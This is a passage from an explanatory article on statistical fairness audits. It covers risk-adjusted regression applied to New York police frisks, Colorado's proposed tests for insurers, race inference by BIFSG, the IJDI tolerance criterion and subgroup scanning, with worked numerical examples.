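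The auditor trains a model to predict the outcome from all the information available before the decision, including race and any proxies for it. For frisks, the outcome is whether officers would find a weapon if they frisked the person. Including race keeps the estimates accurate for each group. A model of reoffending that ignores sex, for example, will overstate women's risk. The auditor can include race in the model without endorsing its use in deciding whom to frisk.

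**Regress the decision on group and estimated risk.** The auditor then drops every other control and fits this equation:

log-odds of the decision = θ(group) + g(estimated risk)

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The function g describes how the decision changes with risk, whether gradually or with a jump at a threshold. The term θ is the group's effect, set to zero for the comparison group, usually the majority. Raising e to the power of θ gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means members of the group have twice white people's odds of being frisked at the same estimated risk.

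In the diploma example, the auditor would replace risk with expected job performance. A diploma would count only as far as it predicts performance. If it doesn't, a worker with a diploma and an otherwise identical worker without one get the same estimate, and the audit still shows the gap between 60% and 30%. This has the same effect as Ayres's cap, but nobody has to choose the cap by hand.

Officers notice things they do not write down, such as how a person answers questions. To test how much these omissions could affect the result, the auditor imagines one unrecorded yes-or-no fact and makes assumptions about how common it is in each group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. With these assumptions, the auditor can recalculate the risks and the odds ratio. Repeating this over a range of assumptions gives the smallest and largest odds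 ratios that the unrecorded fact could produce.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person, or pat down their outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers trained the risk model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, then measured disparities in stops from 2010 and 2011.

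| Odds of a frisk compared with white people | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Ordinary regression with all recorded facts | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger. The model estimated that 2.7% of stopped white people had weapons, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black people and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic people. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic people more often despite their lower estimated risk, so the difference in risk could not justify the disparity. At a level of risk where officers frisked 44% of white people, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that they frisked 61% of Black people.

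Ordinary regression gave a much smaller figure because it controlled for factors like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but hardly predict weapons. To check this explanation, the researchers simulated 10 million stops in which race had no direct effect on the decision to frisk. Because the simulated officers relied on poor indicators, Black and Hispanic people still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked at equal risk. Ordinary regression showed almost no disparity, while risk-adjusted regression came close to the true figures using a sample of 100,000 stops.

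For the sensitivity test, the researchers assumed an unrecorded fact could at most triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than white people at equal risk. The researchers chose that limit because it gave a range wide enough to include the true disparities when they deleted 20 recorded facts about the circumstances of each stop from the simulated data.

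### Where the comparison breaks down

New York's frisks suit the method unusually well, because officers have one main aim and record whether they achieved it. But the police learn whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so the risk model is fitted to people whom officers chose to frisk and then applied to everyone else. If officers frisked people who gave suspicious answers, those they let go were probably less dangerous than the model estimates from their records. The sensitivity test covers this error only within the assumed limits, and the auditor cannot tell from the data whether those limits are wide enough. The problem is worse for a bank that follows a strict cutoff, because it has no repayment records for anyone below the cutoff.

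The analysis also covers only frisks and does not test whether the stops themselves were justified. The low rate of weapons among the Black and Hispanic people stopped may mean that officers stopped them on weaker evidence.

Poor risk estimates can hide discrimination or make it appear where there is none. An auditor who has only postcodes, as the bank did when it scored Group C, cannot detect the unfairness to that group, because nobody in Group A has the same estimated risk. With income records, the auditor would see that the bank refuses low-risk people in Group C while lending to equally low-risk people in Group A. An auditor whose model overstates women's risk could mistake accurate decisions for leniency towards women. If the recorded outcome is biased, the estimated risk will be biased too.

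Decision-makers may have legitimate aims besides reducing risk. Police might argue that frisks deter crime more effectively in some neighbourhoods, so Jung and colleagues also controlled for precinct and type of location. But each added control may bring back included-variable bias, because it may remove more of the gap between groups than the aim justifies.

A single odds ratio can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. In New York, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but frisked Black people more often among those at high risk. Which group appears worse off on average depends on how much weight each level of risk receives.

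Finally, the method checks only that people at equal risk are treated equally. It does not limit how differently people at slightly different risks may be treated, so a tool that flags everyone at 51% risk and nobody at 49% would pass, even if it wrongly flagged far more people in one group than in another. Officers who frisked half of all pedestrians at random would also pass.

### Which controls an insurer may use

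The choice of controls has become a regulatory question for insurers in Colorado. State law bars them from using outside data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The law firm Mayer Brown explains that unfair discrimination requires, among other things, a negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. The law thus allows some disparity if differences in expected losses account for it.

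In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a test for life insurers that use outside data, such as credit histories or shopping habits. Its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require them to estimate each applicant's race and run a regression on approvals. They could control only for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap in approval rates between racial groups of five percentage points or more would trigger further testing, as would a statistically significant difference in premiums of at least 5%.

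This short list protects against included-variable bias, since an insurer could not explain away a gap by controlling for the credit data under examination. But it also omits medical history, which directly affects how long people live, so a gap caused by differences in health would count against the insurer at this stage. The regression contains no estimate of expected losses, even though losses are part of the law's definition. The five-point trigger also stays the same however much the groups differ in risk.

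An insurer that exceeded the trigger would have to run two more regressions with all its variables, one with race and one without. If the coefficient of any outside variable differed between the two, the draft would classify that variable as unfairly discriminatory and require a remedy. Because the draft sets no minimum difference, the rule, taken literally, would apply to almost any variable even slightly correlated with race.

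In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), insurers would have more freedom to choose controls and would also control for the output of their own models. This resembles risk-adjusted regression, but Jung and colleagues estimate risk from actual outcomes, while the industry's test would take the insurer's score as given. If the score were unfair to one group, controlling for it would hide the unfairness, just as controlling for diplomas hides the effect of a diploma rule.

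Colorado has adopted neither version. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a compliance firm's summary, reports that the regulator reissued a bulletin on 10 June 2026 excusing life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until the regulator adopts testing rules. These insurers must still meet other requirements for governing the use of outside data.

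The result of a fairness test can depend heavily on what it controls for. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applied a test modelled on Colorado's draft to car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for the same hypothetical driver in 923 zip codes. After controlling for the average cost of claims in each zip code and whether it was in Chicago, the paper found that every insurer charged more in zip codes where most residents were not white. The gaps ranged from 9% to 43% ($34 to $158 a year), all above a 5% limit. But some of the gap may reflect omitted variables, because the claims data were averages across insurers from several years earlier and Huang and Hooker could not see each company's own risk factors.

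They also found a fault in the usual way of comparing coefficients from regressions with and without race, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices. This overstates the uncertainty so much that none of the 34 insurers showed a significant change in the coefficient. With a corrected formula, all 34 did, and for 16 of them it changed by more than 10%, the minimum Huang and Hooker had set for a meaningful difference.

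### When the auditor has to infer race

Insurers often do not know their customers' race, so under Colorado's draft they must infer it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). This method calculates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their first name, surname and home area are in that group. An auditor can then assign everyone to their most probable group.

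Xin and colleagues tested the consequences on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% described themselves as Black and 22% as white. It also labelled about a third of Black voters white. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same zip code. By self-reported race, these premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters.

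Mislabelling alone should shrink that gap, because each labelled group includes people from other groups. Given the true group averages and the mix of people under each label, people labelled Black would pay on average $2.08 more than the true white average, and people labelled white would pay $0.37 more. The apparent gap would then be $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap.

Yet when the researchers compared actual premiums by inferred race, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true gap. The method uses home address, so its errors tend to place people in the most common group in their area. The label "Black" therefore partly identifies people who live in mostly Black areas, where premiums in these data tend to be higher. After controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).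 For Asian voters, however, the gap before any controls was smaller with inferred race ($1.77) than with self-reported race ($2.04).

An auditor who knows only the inferred labels therefore cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small, and the error could wrongly put an insurer above or below a 5% trigger. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party hold people's self-reported race and link it to the insurer's records, so that the auditor can compare real groups without the insurer learning anyone's race.

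## A tolerance that grows with the difference in risk

Comparing people at equal risk does not limit how differently a tool may treat people whose risks are almost the same. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an extreme example. Every defendant in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, and every defendant in another has a 49% chance. A tool predicts these risks exactly and labels everyone above 50% as high risk. It therefore flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. The scores are perfectly calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, so risk-adjusted regression would show no discrimination.

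Menghani and colleagues argue that a two-point difference in risk between groups cannot justify a 100-point gap, but they would consider the same gap justified if the groups' risks were 99% and 1%. The gap an auditor accepts should therefore grow with the difference between the groups' risks. Menghani and colleagues call any larger gap an insufficiently justified disparate impact (IJDI).

### The criterion

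The IJDI criterion compares one group with everyone else in the data. If the group has the higher average risk, its false positive rate is acceptable when:

FPR of the group − FPR of everyone else ≤ lambda × (average risk of the group − average risk of everyone else)

The tolerance parameter, lambda, sets how many points of error-rate gap are allowed for each point of difference in average risk. With a lambda of 2, a 10-point difference in risk justifies a gap of up to 20 points. A lambda of 0 allows no gap, so the criterion becomes error rate balance.

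The criterion for true positives has the same form, but uses TPR instead of FPR and has its own lambda. It detects when a tool flags a much larger share of the people who have the outcome in one group than in another.

The averages do not cover the whole of each group. For the FPR criterion, average risk means the average among people without the outcome, because only they can be false positives. A defendant who was never rearrested may still have had a 60% risk of it. For the TPR criterion, the average is taken among people with the outcome. Menghani and colleagues often call the difference between these averages a difference in base rates, but it is not the same number. If the risks are accurate, the averages are related to the base rate as follows:

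- average risk of people without the outcome = base rate − (variance of risk ÷ share without the outcome)
- average risk of people with the outcome = base rate + (variance of risk ÷ base rate).

Variance measures how widely risk is spread within the group, so two groups with the same base rate can have different averages.

The auditor has to estimate these risks from the data instead of using the scores of the tool under audit. Otherwise, a tool that overestimated one group's risk would also increase that group's allowance.

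If a group's average risk is the same as everyone else's or lower, a separate rule requires its FPR to be no higher than theirs, whatever the value of lambda. Without this rule, the formula would require a low-risk group to have a lower FPR by a set margin, which Menghani and colleagues consider too strict.

### The break-even tolerance

Groups A and B, the invented groups whose members each have a 60% or 20% risk, illustrate the criterion. The tool flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

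| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 33.3% | 11.1% | 22.2 points |
| Average risk, people without the outcome | 33.3% | 24.4% | 8.9 points |
| TPR | 75% | 42.9% | 32.1 points |
| Average risk, people with the outcome | 50% | 37.1% | 12.9 points |

Dividing the gap in FPR by the difference in risk gives 22.2 ÷ 8.9 = 2.5. This is the break-even tolerance, the value of lambda at which the observed gap is exactly justified. The gap is insufficiently justified at any lower value and passes at any higher one. An auditor who mistakenly used the 12-point difference in base rates instead would get a break-even tolerance of 1.85, and would approve the gap at a lambda of 2 when it should fail.

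The break-even tolerance for TPR is also 2.5, which follows from the gap between the two risk levels. If 1% of a group's members moved from 20% risk to 60% risk, the share flagged would rise by 1 percentage point and the average risk by 0.4 percentage points. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, however many people are at each level. The same reasoning gives 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, for the groups at 51% and 49%, and 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02, for the groups at 99% and 1%.

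In cases like these, the result depends on the distance between the risk levels, not on the size of the gap. Suppose 490 members of Group B, instead of 200, were at 60% risk, making the group nearly identical to Group A. The FPR gap would shrink to 0.9 points, but it would still be insufficiently justified at a lambda of 2 because the difference in risk would shrink in proportion. In practice, a gap that small would rarely be statistically significant.

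Menghani and colleagues applied the criterion to ProPublica's COMPAS data, where the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 22.0% for everyone else. They found a violation when lambda was below about 3, so whether the gap counts as unjustified depends on how lambda is chosen.

### Deriving lambda from costs

Menghani and colleagues derive lambda by weighing the harm of a disparity against the benefit of flagging a riskier group. The derivation starts with one person whose risk is p. Flagging this person prevents a false negative with probability p and causes a false positive with probability 1 − p, so the expected benefit is:

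p × cost of a false negative − (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

This equals p × (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) − cost of a false positive. The last term is the same for everyone, so if a group's risk is above average, flagging one of its members has a larger benefit than flagging someone of average risk. The extra benefit is the sum of the two costs multiplied by the difference in risk. Adding this up over the group's members without the outcome gives the total extra benefit.

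On the other side is the harm of the disparity. Menghani and colleagues multiply the number of people without the outcome in the group by the amount by which the group's FPR exceeds the overall FPR. The result is the group's excess false positives, meaning those it would not have had at the overall rate. Each is assumed to impose a fixed cost on society in addition to the ordinary cost of a false positive. The disparity is justified if this total harm is no greater than the total benefit, which gives:

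lambda = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) ÷ cost of the disparity

Across Groups A and B, the tool wrongly flags 280 of the 1,320 people without the outcome, or 21.2%. At that rate, Group A would have had 127 false positives, but it had 200, about 73 more. If all three costs equal 1, the harm is 73. The average risk of Group A's 600 members without the outcome is 4.8 points above the overall average, so the benefit is 2 × 600 × 0.048, or about 58. The harm exceeds the benefit, so the gap is unjustified, as it should be at a lambda of 2.

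The derivation compares the group with the overall average, while the criterion compares it with everyone else. The two comparisons are equivalent because switching from the first to the second multiplies both the gap in FPR and the difference in risk by the same factor (1.83 for Group A).

The benefit in this derivation does not depend on whom the tool flags, which is a weakness. The figure of 58 is the extra value of flagging all 600 people in Group A who do not have the outcome. It would be the same if the tool flagged 200 of them at 20% risk and did not flag those at 60%. The calculation therefore does not show that the tool's decisions did enough good to outweigh the disparity.

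### Does harm grow in proportion to the gap?

The derivation also assumes that doubling the gap doubles the harm, which is why the allowance rises in a straight line. Menghani and colleagues state this assumption but offer no evidence for it.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, make a similar straight-line assumption for a different purpose. They study how a public defender's office could share out free rides to court, and score each policy by its benefits minus a penalty for unequal spending across groups. The penalty is the gap in spending multiplied by a constant, which they also call lambda. Their lambda works in the opposite direction, since a larger value means less tolerance for a gap. They chose a proportional penalty because it lets a computer find the best policy quickly. A penalty based on the square of the gap would be possible but harder to compute.

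The choice has large effects. Suppose harm grows with the square of the gap, and both versions of the rule allow a 20-point gap for a 10-point difference in risk.

| Difference in average risk | Gap allowed, proportional harm | Gap allowed, squared harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 40 points | 80 points | 40 points |

The squared version is more lenient when groups are similar and much stricter when they are far apart. This may be closer to how people experience disparities, since few would notice a gap of one or two points, but a gap of 80 points could destroy a community's trust in the courts. The proportional version also no longer limits the gap once the difference in risk is large enough. With a lambda of 5, a 20-point difference in risk justifies a gap of 100 points, the largest possible.

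### Asking a policy-maker

To use the formula, an auditor needs two ratios: the harm of a false negative relative to a false positive, and the harm of the disparity relative to a false positive. Analysts often ask decision-makers for the first. Menghani and colleagues propose a question about two imaginary systems for predicting reoffending to get the second.

The policy-maker learns that each system was tried on 100 people from each of two groups, none of whom reoffended. System 1 wrongly labels 40% of one group and 20% of the other as high risk, or 30% overall. System 2 wrongly labels the same percentage of both groups. How high would that percentage have to be before the policy-maker preferred System 1?

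Someone who answers 35% would accept 70 false positives instead of 60 to remove the gap. Under System 1, the worse-off group has 10 more false positives than it would at the average rate of 30%. Since this person would accept 10 additional errors to avoid an excess of 10, the cost of the disparity equals the cost of a false positive. In general, if the two rates are z1 and z2 and the answer is z3, all in per cent:

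cost of the disparity ÷ cost of a false positive = (4 × z3 − 2 × z1 − 2 × z2) ÷ |z1 − z2|

The table shows what different answers would mean for Groups A and B, whose gap is 22.2 points, if false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

| Answer | Additional errors accepted | Relative cost of the disparity | Lambda | Gap allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | no limit | any | justified |
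| 33% | 6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 29.6 points | justified |
| 34% | 8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 22.2 points | exactly justified |
| 35% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 17.8 points | unjustified |
| 40% | 20 | 2 | 1 | 8.9 points | unjustified |

Changing the answer to a hypothetical question by two percentage points reverses the result, and few people could say with confidence whether they meant 33% or 35%.

The weight given to a false negative matters just as much. If a policy-maker answers 35% but considers a missed reoffender three times as bad as a wrongly flagged defendant, lambda is (1 + 3) ÷ 1 = 4, and the gap is justified. Of two people who dislike disparities equally, the one who worries more about crime will therefore tolerate larger disparities under this formula.

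An auditor can partly check an agency's stated costs against its tool's threshold. By the formula for expected benefit, flagging a person is worthwhile when their risk exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The threshold should therefore be 50% if the two costs are equal, and 25% if a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive. An agency is inconsistent if it claims that three-to-one ratio to justify its disparities but flags people only above 50%.

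Menghani and colleagues also suggest asking the question several times with different rates and fitting a straight line through the answers. This would reduce the effect of a careless answer, but it could hide evidence against the assumption that harm is proportional to the gap. Suppose a policy-maker would accept an increase of 5 points in the overall FPR to remove a 20-point gap, and 20 points to remove a 40-point gap. The first answer implies a lambda of 2 and the second a lambda of 1, as would happen if harm grew with the square of the gap. The fitted line gives a lambda of 1.1, which misrepresents the policy-maker's view of small gaps and hides the fact that, for them, harm grows faster than the gap. An auditor should therefore look at the separate answers before fitting the line.

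The question leaves out why the two groups' rates differ and how risky their members are. Some people may dislike the gap because they suspect discrimination, and would accept a larger one if they knew it came from a single threshold. The authors describe the question as an example and leave open whether people can choose sensible values this way.

### Equal base rates and unequal spread

A tool can fail the IJDI criterion even if it predicts risk accurately and applies the same threshold to everyone. Group C has the same 40% base rate as Group A, but each of its 1,000 members has exactly a 40% risk. With a threshold of 50%, the FPR is 33.3% for Group A and zero for Group C. Among people without the outcome, the average risk is 33.3% in Group A and 40% in Group C. Because Group A has the higher FPR despite its lower average risk, the tool fails the criterion at every value of lambda.

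The criterion for true positives gives a different answer. Among people with the outcome, Group A's average risk is 50% and Group C's is 40%. The TPR gap is 75 points, so a lambda of at least 7.5 would justify it. If the threshold fell to 30%, the tool would flag everyone in Group C, and the pattern would reverse.

| | Group with the higher error rate | Break-even for FPR | Break-even for TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
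| Threshold at 50% | Group A | none | 7.5 |
| Threshold at 30% | Group C | 10 | none |

Both failures occur because the criterion uses only the average risk, not its spread. An auditor who finds a gap that fails at every lambda should check the two groups' risk distributions before concluding that the tool discriminates. The failure might still be informative, since Group C's lack of spread could mean that the tool has worse information about that group's members.

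### A double standard that passes

The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the tool still flags everyone at 60% risk in Groups A and B, but also flags 125 of the 500 members of Group A at 20% risk. Of these 125, 25 have the outcome and 100 do not. The tool flags nobody at 20% risk in Group B, so Group A now faces a harsher standard.

Group A's false positives rise from 200 to 300, and its FPR from 33.3% to 50%. Group B's FPR is still 11.1%, which makes the gap 38.9 points. The groups' risks have not changed, so the difference in average risk is still 8.9 points and the break-even tolerance is about 4.4. With a lambda of 5, the criterion allows a gap of 44.4 points, so the tool passes. It also passes the test for true positives, where the gap is 38.4 points and the allowance is 64.3.

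Comparing people at equal risk reveals the problem. Among those at 20% risk, the tool flags 25% of Group A and none of Group B.

The single threshold passes only if lambda is at least 2.5. A higher lambda leaves room for discrimination against Group A. At a lambda of 5, the tool could flag a third of Group A's 20%-risk members who do not have the outcome. At 10, it could flag every member of Group A, including all 500 at 20% risk, and still meet both criteria.

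A tool that applies a double standard can pass even with a lambda of zero. If it equalised both error rates by flagging Group B's members more readily than Group A's at each level of risk, there would be no gap in error rates to justify.

### Is a large lambda the same as comparing at equal risk?

Menghani and colleagues present lambda as a scale between two existing standards. When lambda is zero, the criterion is error rate balance. As lambda grows, they write, the criterion "aligns closely with risk-adjusted regression", the method of Jung and colleagues. They reason that both would then excuse any gap in error rates given even a slight difference in risk.

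This is true of the groups at 51% and 49%, where everyone in a group has the same risk, but not in general. With a very large lambda, the criterion checks only whether the group with the higher error rate also has the higher average risk, whereas risk-adjusted regression checks whether the tool treats people at the same risk alike. The tool that flags 125 low-risk members of Group A passes the first check but fails the second. For Groups A and C, the FPR gap fails the criterion at every lambda, even though a comparison at equal risk would reveal no double standard.

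The mistake affects one of the paper's conclusions. In a simulation based on the COMPAS data, Menghani and colleagues lowered the threshold for one subgroup and tested which values of lambda would reveal the change. Intermediate values worked better than zero or large values, and they concluded that their method outperforms risk-adjusted regression. But they used a large lambda as a stand-in instead of running the regression, which is designed to find exactly this kind of fault.

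The two methods work better together. A comparison at equal risk can reveal a double standard, and the IJDI criterion can then limit the gap that a single sharp threshold produces.

### Who sets the tolerance

The same disparity can pass or fail depending on lambda, so whoever chooses lambda has considerable power over the result. Menghani and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limitation of their criterion, and ask whether the person choosing would adequately represent the people affected. They suggest that auditors could ask many different groups for their preferences, especially people affected by the tool who would otherwise have no say. Alternatively, auditors could run the audit with a wide range of values for lambda and let readers judge by the value they prefer.

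Asking more people may not produce agreement. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) polled 144 Americans about free rides to court in an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents. Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more, and giving them a larger share meant fewer people would get to court overall. Only 19% of respondents chose the policy that got the most people to court. The most common choice was to divide the rides equally between the groups, but many respondents wanted to give Black residents more than half. The authors add that even identifying whose preferences should count is hard.

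In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report a similar poll of 136 people. Democrats and Republicans gave about the same answer on average, but opinions varied widely within each party. An average lambda would therefore misrepresent the views of many of the people polled.

People affected by a tool may also be less tolerant than the experts who audit it. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model and set the largest unfairness they would accept. Most of their limits were below 6%, whereas experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. Participants accepted less unfairness when they thought it would do more harm, but they did not agree on specific limits. For Groups A and B, a 6-point limit on the FPR gap would mean a lambda of only about 0.7.

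These limits are not direct evidence about lambda, because participants applied them to several different measures of fairness and did not set them per point of difference in risk. The analysis also left out four participants who thought lending should simply reflect people's ability to repay. They may well have been the most willing to accept a gap that risk explains.

Very low tolerances can leave people in both groups worse off, as in the diabetes example. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that removing a gap of less than two points in missed cases would require screening white patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%, instead of screening everyone above 1.5%.

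An auditor can avoid choosing one value of lambda by running the audit with many values or by reporting the break-even tolerance. Readers who learn that a gap needs a lambda of 2.5 to count as justified can compare that with the tolerance they think is reasonable. But an agency still has to decide whether to keep using the tool. Menghani and colleagues accept that a range of results may not be enough for this decision, and they think it should depend on more than the IJDI criterion anyway. If an agency wants a definite limit, it should choose lambda before the auditor calculates the gap. Otherwise it could look up the break-even tolerance and choose a slightly higher value so that the tool passes.

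### A fixed limit instead

Another option is a fixed tolerance, a maximum gap that does not depend on the groups' risks. Colorado's proposed five-point trigger for life insurers works this way. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops statistical tests for whether a gap exceeds such a tolerance, but leaves the choice of tolerance to the legal, ethical or practical context.

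Menghani and colleagues object that a fixed limit treats very different situations alike. They think a 20-point gap in FPR might be acceptable between groups at 99% and 1% risk but not between groups at 51% and 49%. But a fixed limit requires no estimates of risk, so mistakes in those estimates cannot enlarge the allowance. It can also catch some discrimination that a generous lambda would miss. For example, a limit of 25 points would allow the 22.2-point gap that the single threshold produces between Groups A and B, but not the 38.9-point gap that the double standard produces. This works only because 25 is between the two figures, and an auditor would not know in advance where to set the limit.

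### The Objective Fairness Index

*Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) adjusts for base rates without a tolerance parameter. Its Objective Fairness Index compares how often each group receives a favourable decision with how often its members turn out to deserve one. The authors base this on the principle, found in US employment law and elsewhere, that an accurate and relevant test does not discriminate merely because groups perform differently on it.

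For each group, the auditor subtracts the share of people with the favourable outcome from the share who received the favourable decision. The index is the difference between the two groups' results, so it is zero when the gap in decisions equals the gap in outcomes. For tools like COMPAS, people receive the favourable decision if they are not flagged, and have the favourable outcome if they are not rearrested.

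In Group A, the tool leaves 50% of people unflagged and 60% do not have the outcome, a difference of −0.10. In Group B, the figures are 80% and 72%, a difference of +0.08. The index for Group A relative to Group B is therefore −0.18, which suggests that the tool disadvantages Group A.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin claim that unequal decisions reflect wider social conditions if the index is close to zero, and a discriminatory algorithm if it is far from zero. In an example using census data from Georgia, a model predicted employment for Pacific Islanders more often than for seven of eight other racial groups. After the adjustment for actual employment, the index showed an advantage for Pacific Islanders in only two of the eight comparisons.

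The claim does not hold in general. The tool in Groups A and B uses accurate risks and one threshold, yet its index is not zero. The threshold flags everyone with a 60% risk and no one with a 20% risk, so the share flagged in a group rarely equals its base rate. For the groups at 51% and 49%, the index is −0.98, close in size to half its theoretical maximum of 2.

A discriminatory tool can also have an index of exactly zero. Suppose a tool ignored risk and flagged a random 40% of Group A and a random 28% of Group B, matching their base rates. In each group, it would wrongly flag as many people as it wrongly left unflagged, so the errors would cancel out. Yet the tool would be useless for prediction, and it would flag members of Group A more often than equally risky members of Group B.

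The index also needs a cut-off for what counts as far from zero. Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose at most 0.3 in either direction, and recommend a smaller limit for tools that should do better than chance, such as those predicting reoffending. They say that 0.3 comes from the standard deviation of the index across all possible tables of results, with every table counted equally. But their proof gives a standard deviation of about 0.32 for one group's result, which would make it about 0.45 for the difference between two independent groups. Neither figure helps determine how much disparity is acceptable, since real tools do not produce every possible table equally often.

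The missing limit matters for their conclusion about COMPAS. They report that the index shows algorithmic bias against some racial groups even if the arrest records are taken as correct. But in ProPublica's table, the index for Black defendants relative to white defendants is −0.12, well within the 0.3 limit, and they do not specify the smaller limit that would make it evidence of bias.

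## Searching for subgroups and testing the size of the gap

The comparisons so far involve groups the auditor chose in advance, such as Black and white defendants. A tool can pass every such comparison and still treat a combination of groups badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical tool that flags all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and the outcome is unrelated to race and sex, the FPR is 50% for Black people, white people, men and women alike, but 100% for Black men and zero for Black women.

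An auditor can find this pattern only by checking combinations. That makes the search much larger and splits the data into smaller groups, where chance alone can produce large gaps.

### The size of the search

Menghani and colleagues describe each person in ProPublica's COMPAS data by sex, race (six categories), whether they are under 25, prior offences (none, one to five, or more than five) and whether the charge is a misdemeanour or a felony. A subgroup can include any selection of values for each attribute, such as Black and Hispanic women under 25. Race alone allows 63 selections (2⁶ − 1), and the five attributes together define 3 × 63 × 3 × 7 × 3 = 11,907 subgroups. A computer can check all of them one by one. But the paper uses nine attributes to describe the 1,000 bank customers in the German Credit data, a standard test set, and these define about 24 billion subgroups.

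Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is as hard as finding the rule of a given type that best fits noisy data. That problem is intractable in the worst case, so auditors can't count on a fast search to always find the worst-treated subgroup. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules, and auditors can use them to look for unfair subgroups.

An auditor searching for subgroups also has to exclude groups defined only by the tool's errors. Any imperfect tool has an error rate of 100% among the people it got wrong, so an auditor who could define groups without restriction would always find unfairness. Limiting the search to groups described by a few attributes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

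### Scanning for the largest unexplained gap

Menghani and colleagues search with a method called IJDI-Scan. They built it on Bias Scan, which Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill, one of the IJDI paper's authors, published in 2016 to find subgroups whose risks a model overestimates or underestimates. IJDI-Scan instead looks for subgroups that a tool flags more often than their risk justifies. For false positives, it has six steps:

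1. Keep only the people without the outcome.
2. Estimate each person's risk from the data.
3. Calculate each person's expected flag rate, which is the average FPR plus lambda times the amount by which their risk exceeds the average.
4. Search for the subgroup whose flags most exceed its expected rates.
5. Check the expected rates for two faults, repair any that appear and search again.
6. Test whether chance could have produced a result as extreme.

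To check true positives, the auditor keeps the people with the outcome in the first step and uses the average TPR in the third.

Groups A and B show how the third and fourth steps work. Together they have 1,320 people without the outcome, whose average FPR is 21.2% and average risk is 28.5%. With a lambda of 2, a person at 60% risk has an expected flag rate of 21.2% + 2 × (60% − 28.5%), or 84.2%.

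| | Lambda 0 | Lambda 2 | Lambda 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected flag rate at 60% risk | 21.2% | 84.2% | 100% |
| Expected flag rate at 20% risk | 21.2% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Expected false positives in Group A | 127 | 185 | 200 |
| Actual false positives in Group A | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Group A's score | 23.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

The score in the last row is a log-likelihood ratio comparing two explanations of the flags. In the first, the expected rates are correct for everyone. In the second, the subgroup's odds of a flag are higher than expected by some factor, which the scan chooses to fit the data best. For Group A at a lambda of 2, that factor is about 1.4. A score of 2.5 means the flags are about 12 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. At the break-even tolerance of 2.5, the expected rates match the tool's decisions exactly, so the score is zero.

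The score depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap, so a subgroup of three people cannot score highly merely because the tool flagged all three. Menghani and colleagues consider this an advantage over a fixed limit on the gap, which would treat a gap in a subgroup of three the same as an equal gap in a subgroup of 3,000.

The scan searches for the highest-scoring subgroup by improving one attribute at a time, which avoids checking every subgroup. It starts from a random subgroup, holds four of the five attributes fixed and finds the best selection of values for the fifth. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the work for this step grows in proportion to the number of values instead of doubling with each one. The scan then moves to the next attribute and continues until changing any single attribute no longer raises the score. The search can end at a subgroup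 that only scores better than those differing from it in one attribute, so the scan repeats the search from many random starting points, though it may still miss the highest-scoring subgroup.

### Repairs and the test for chance

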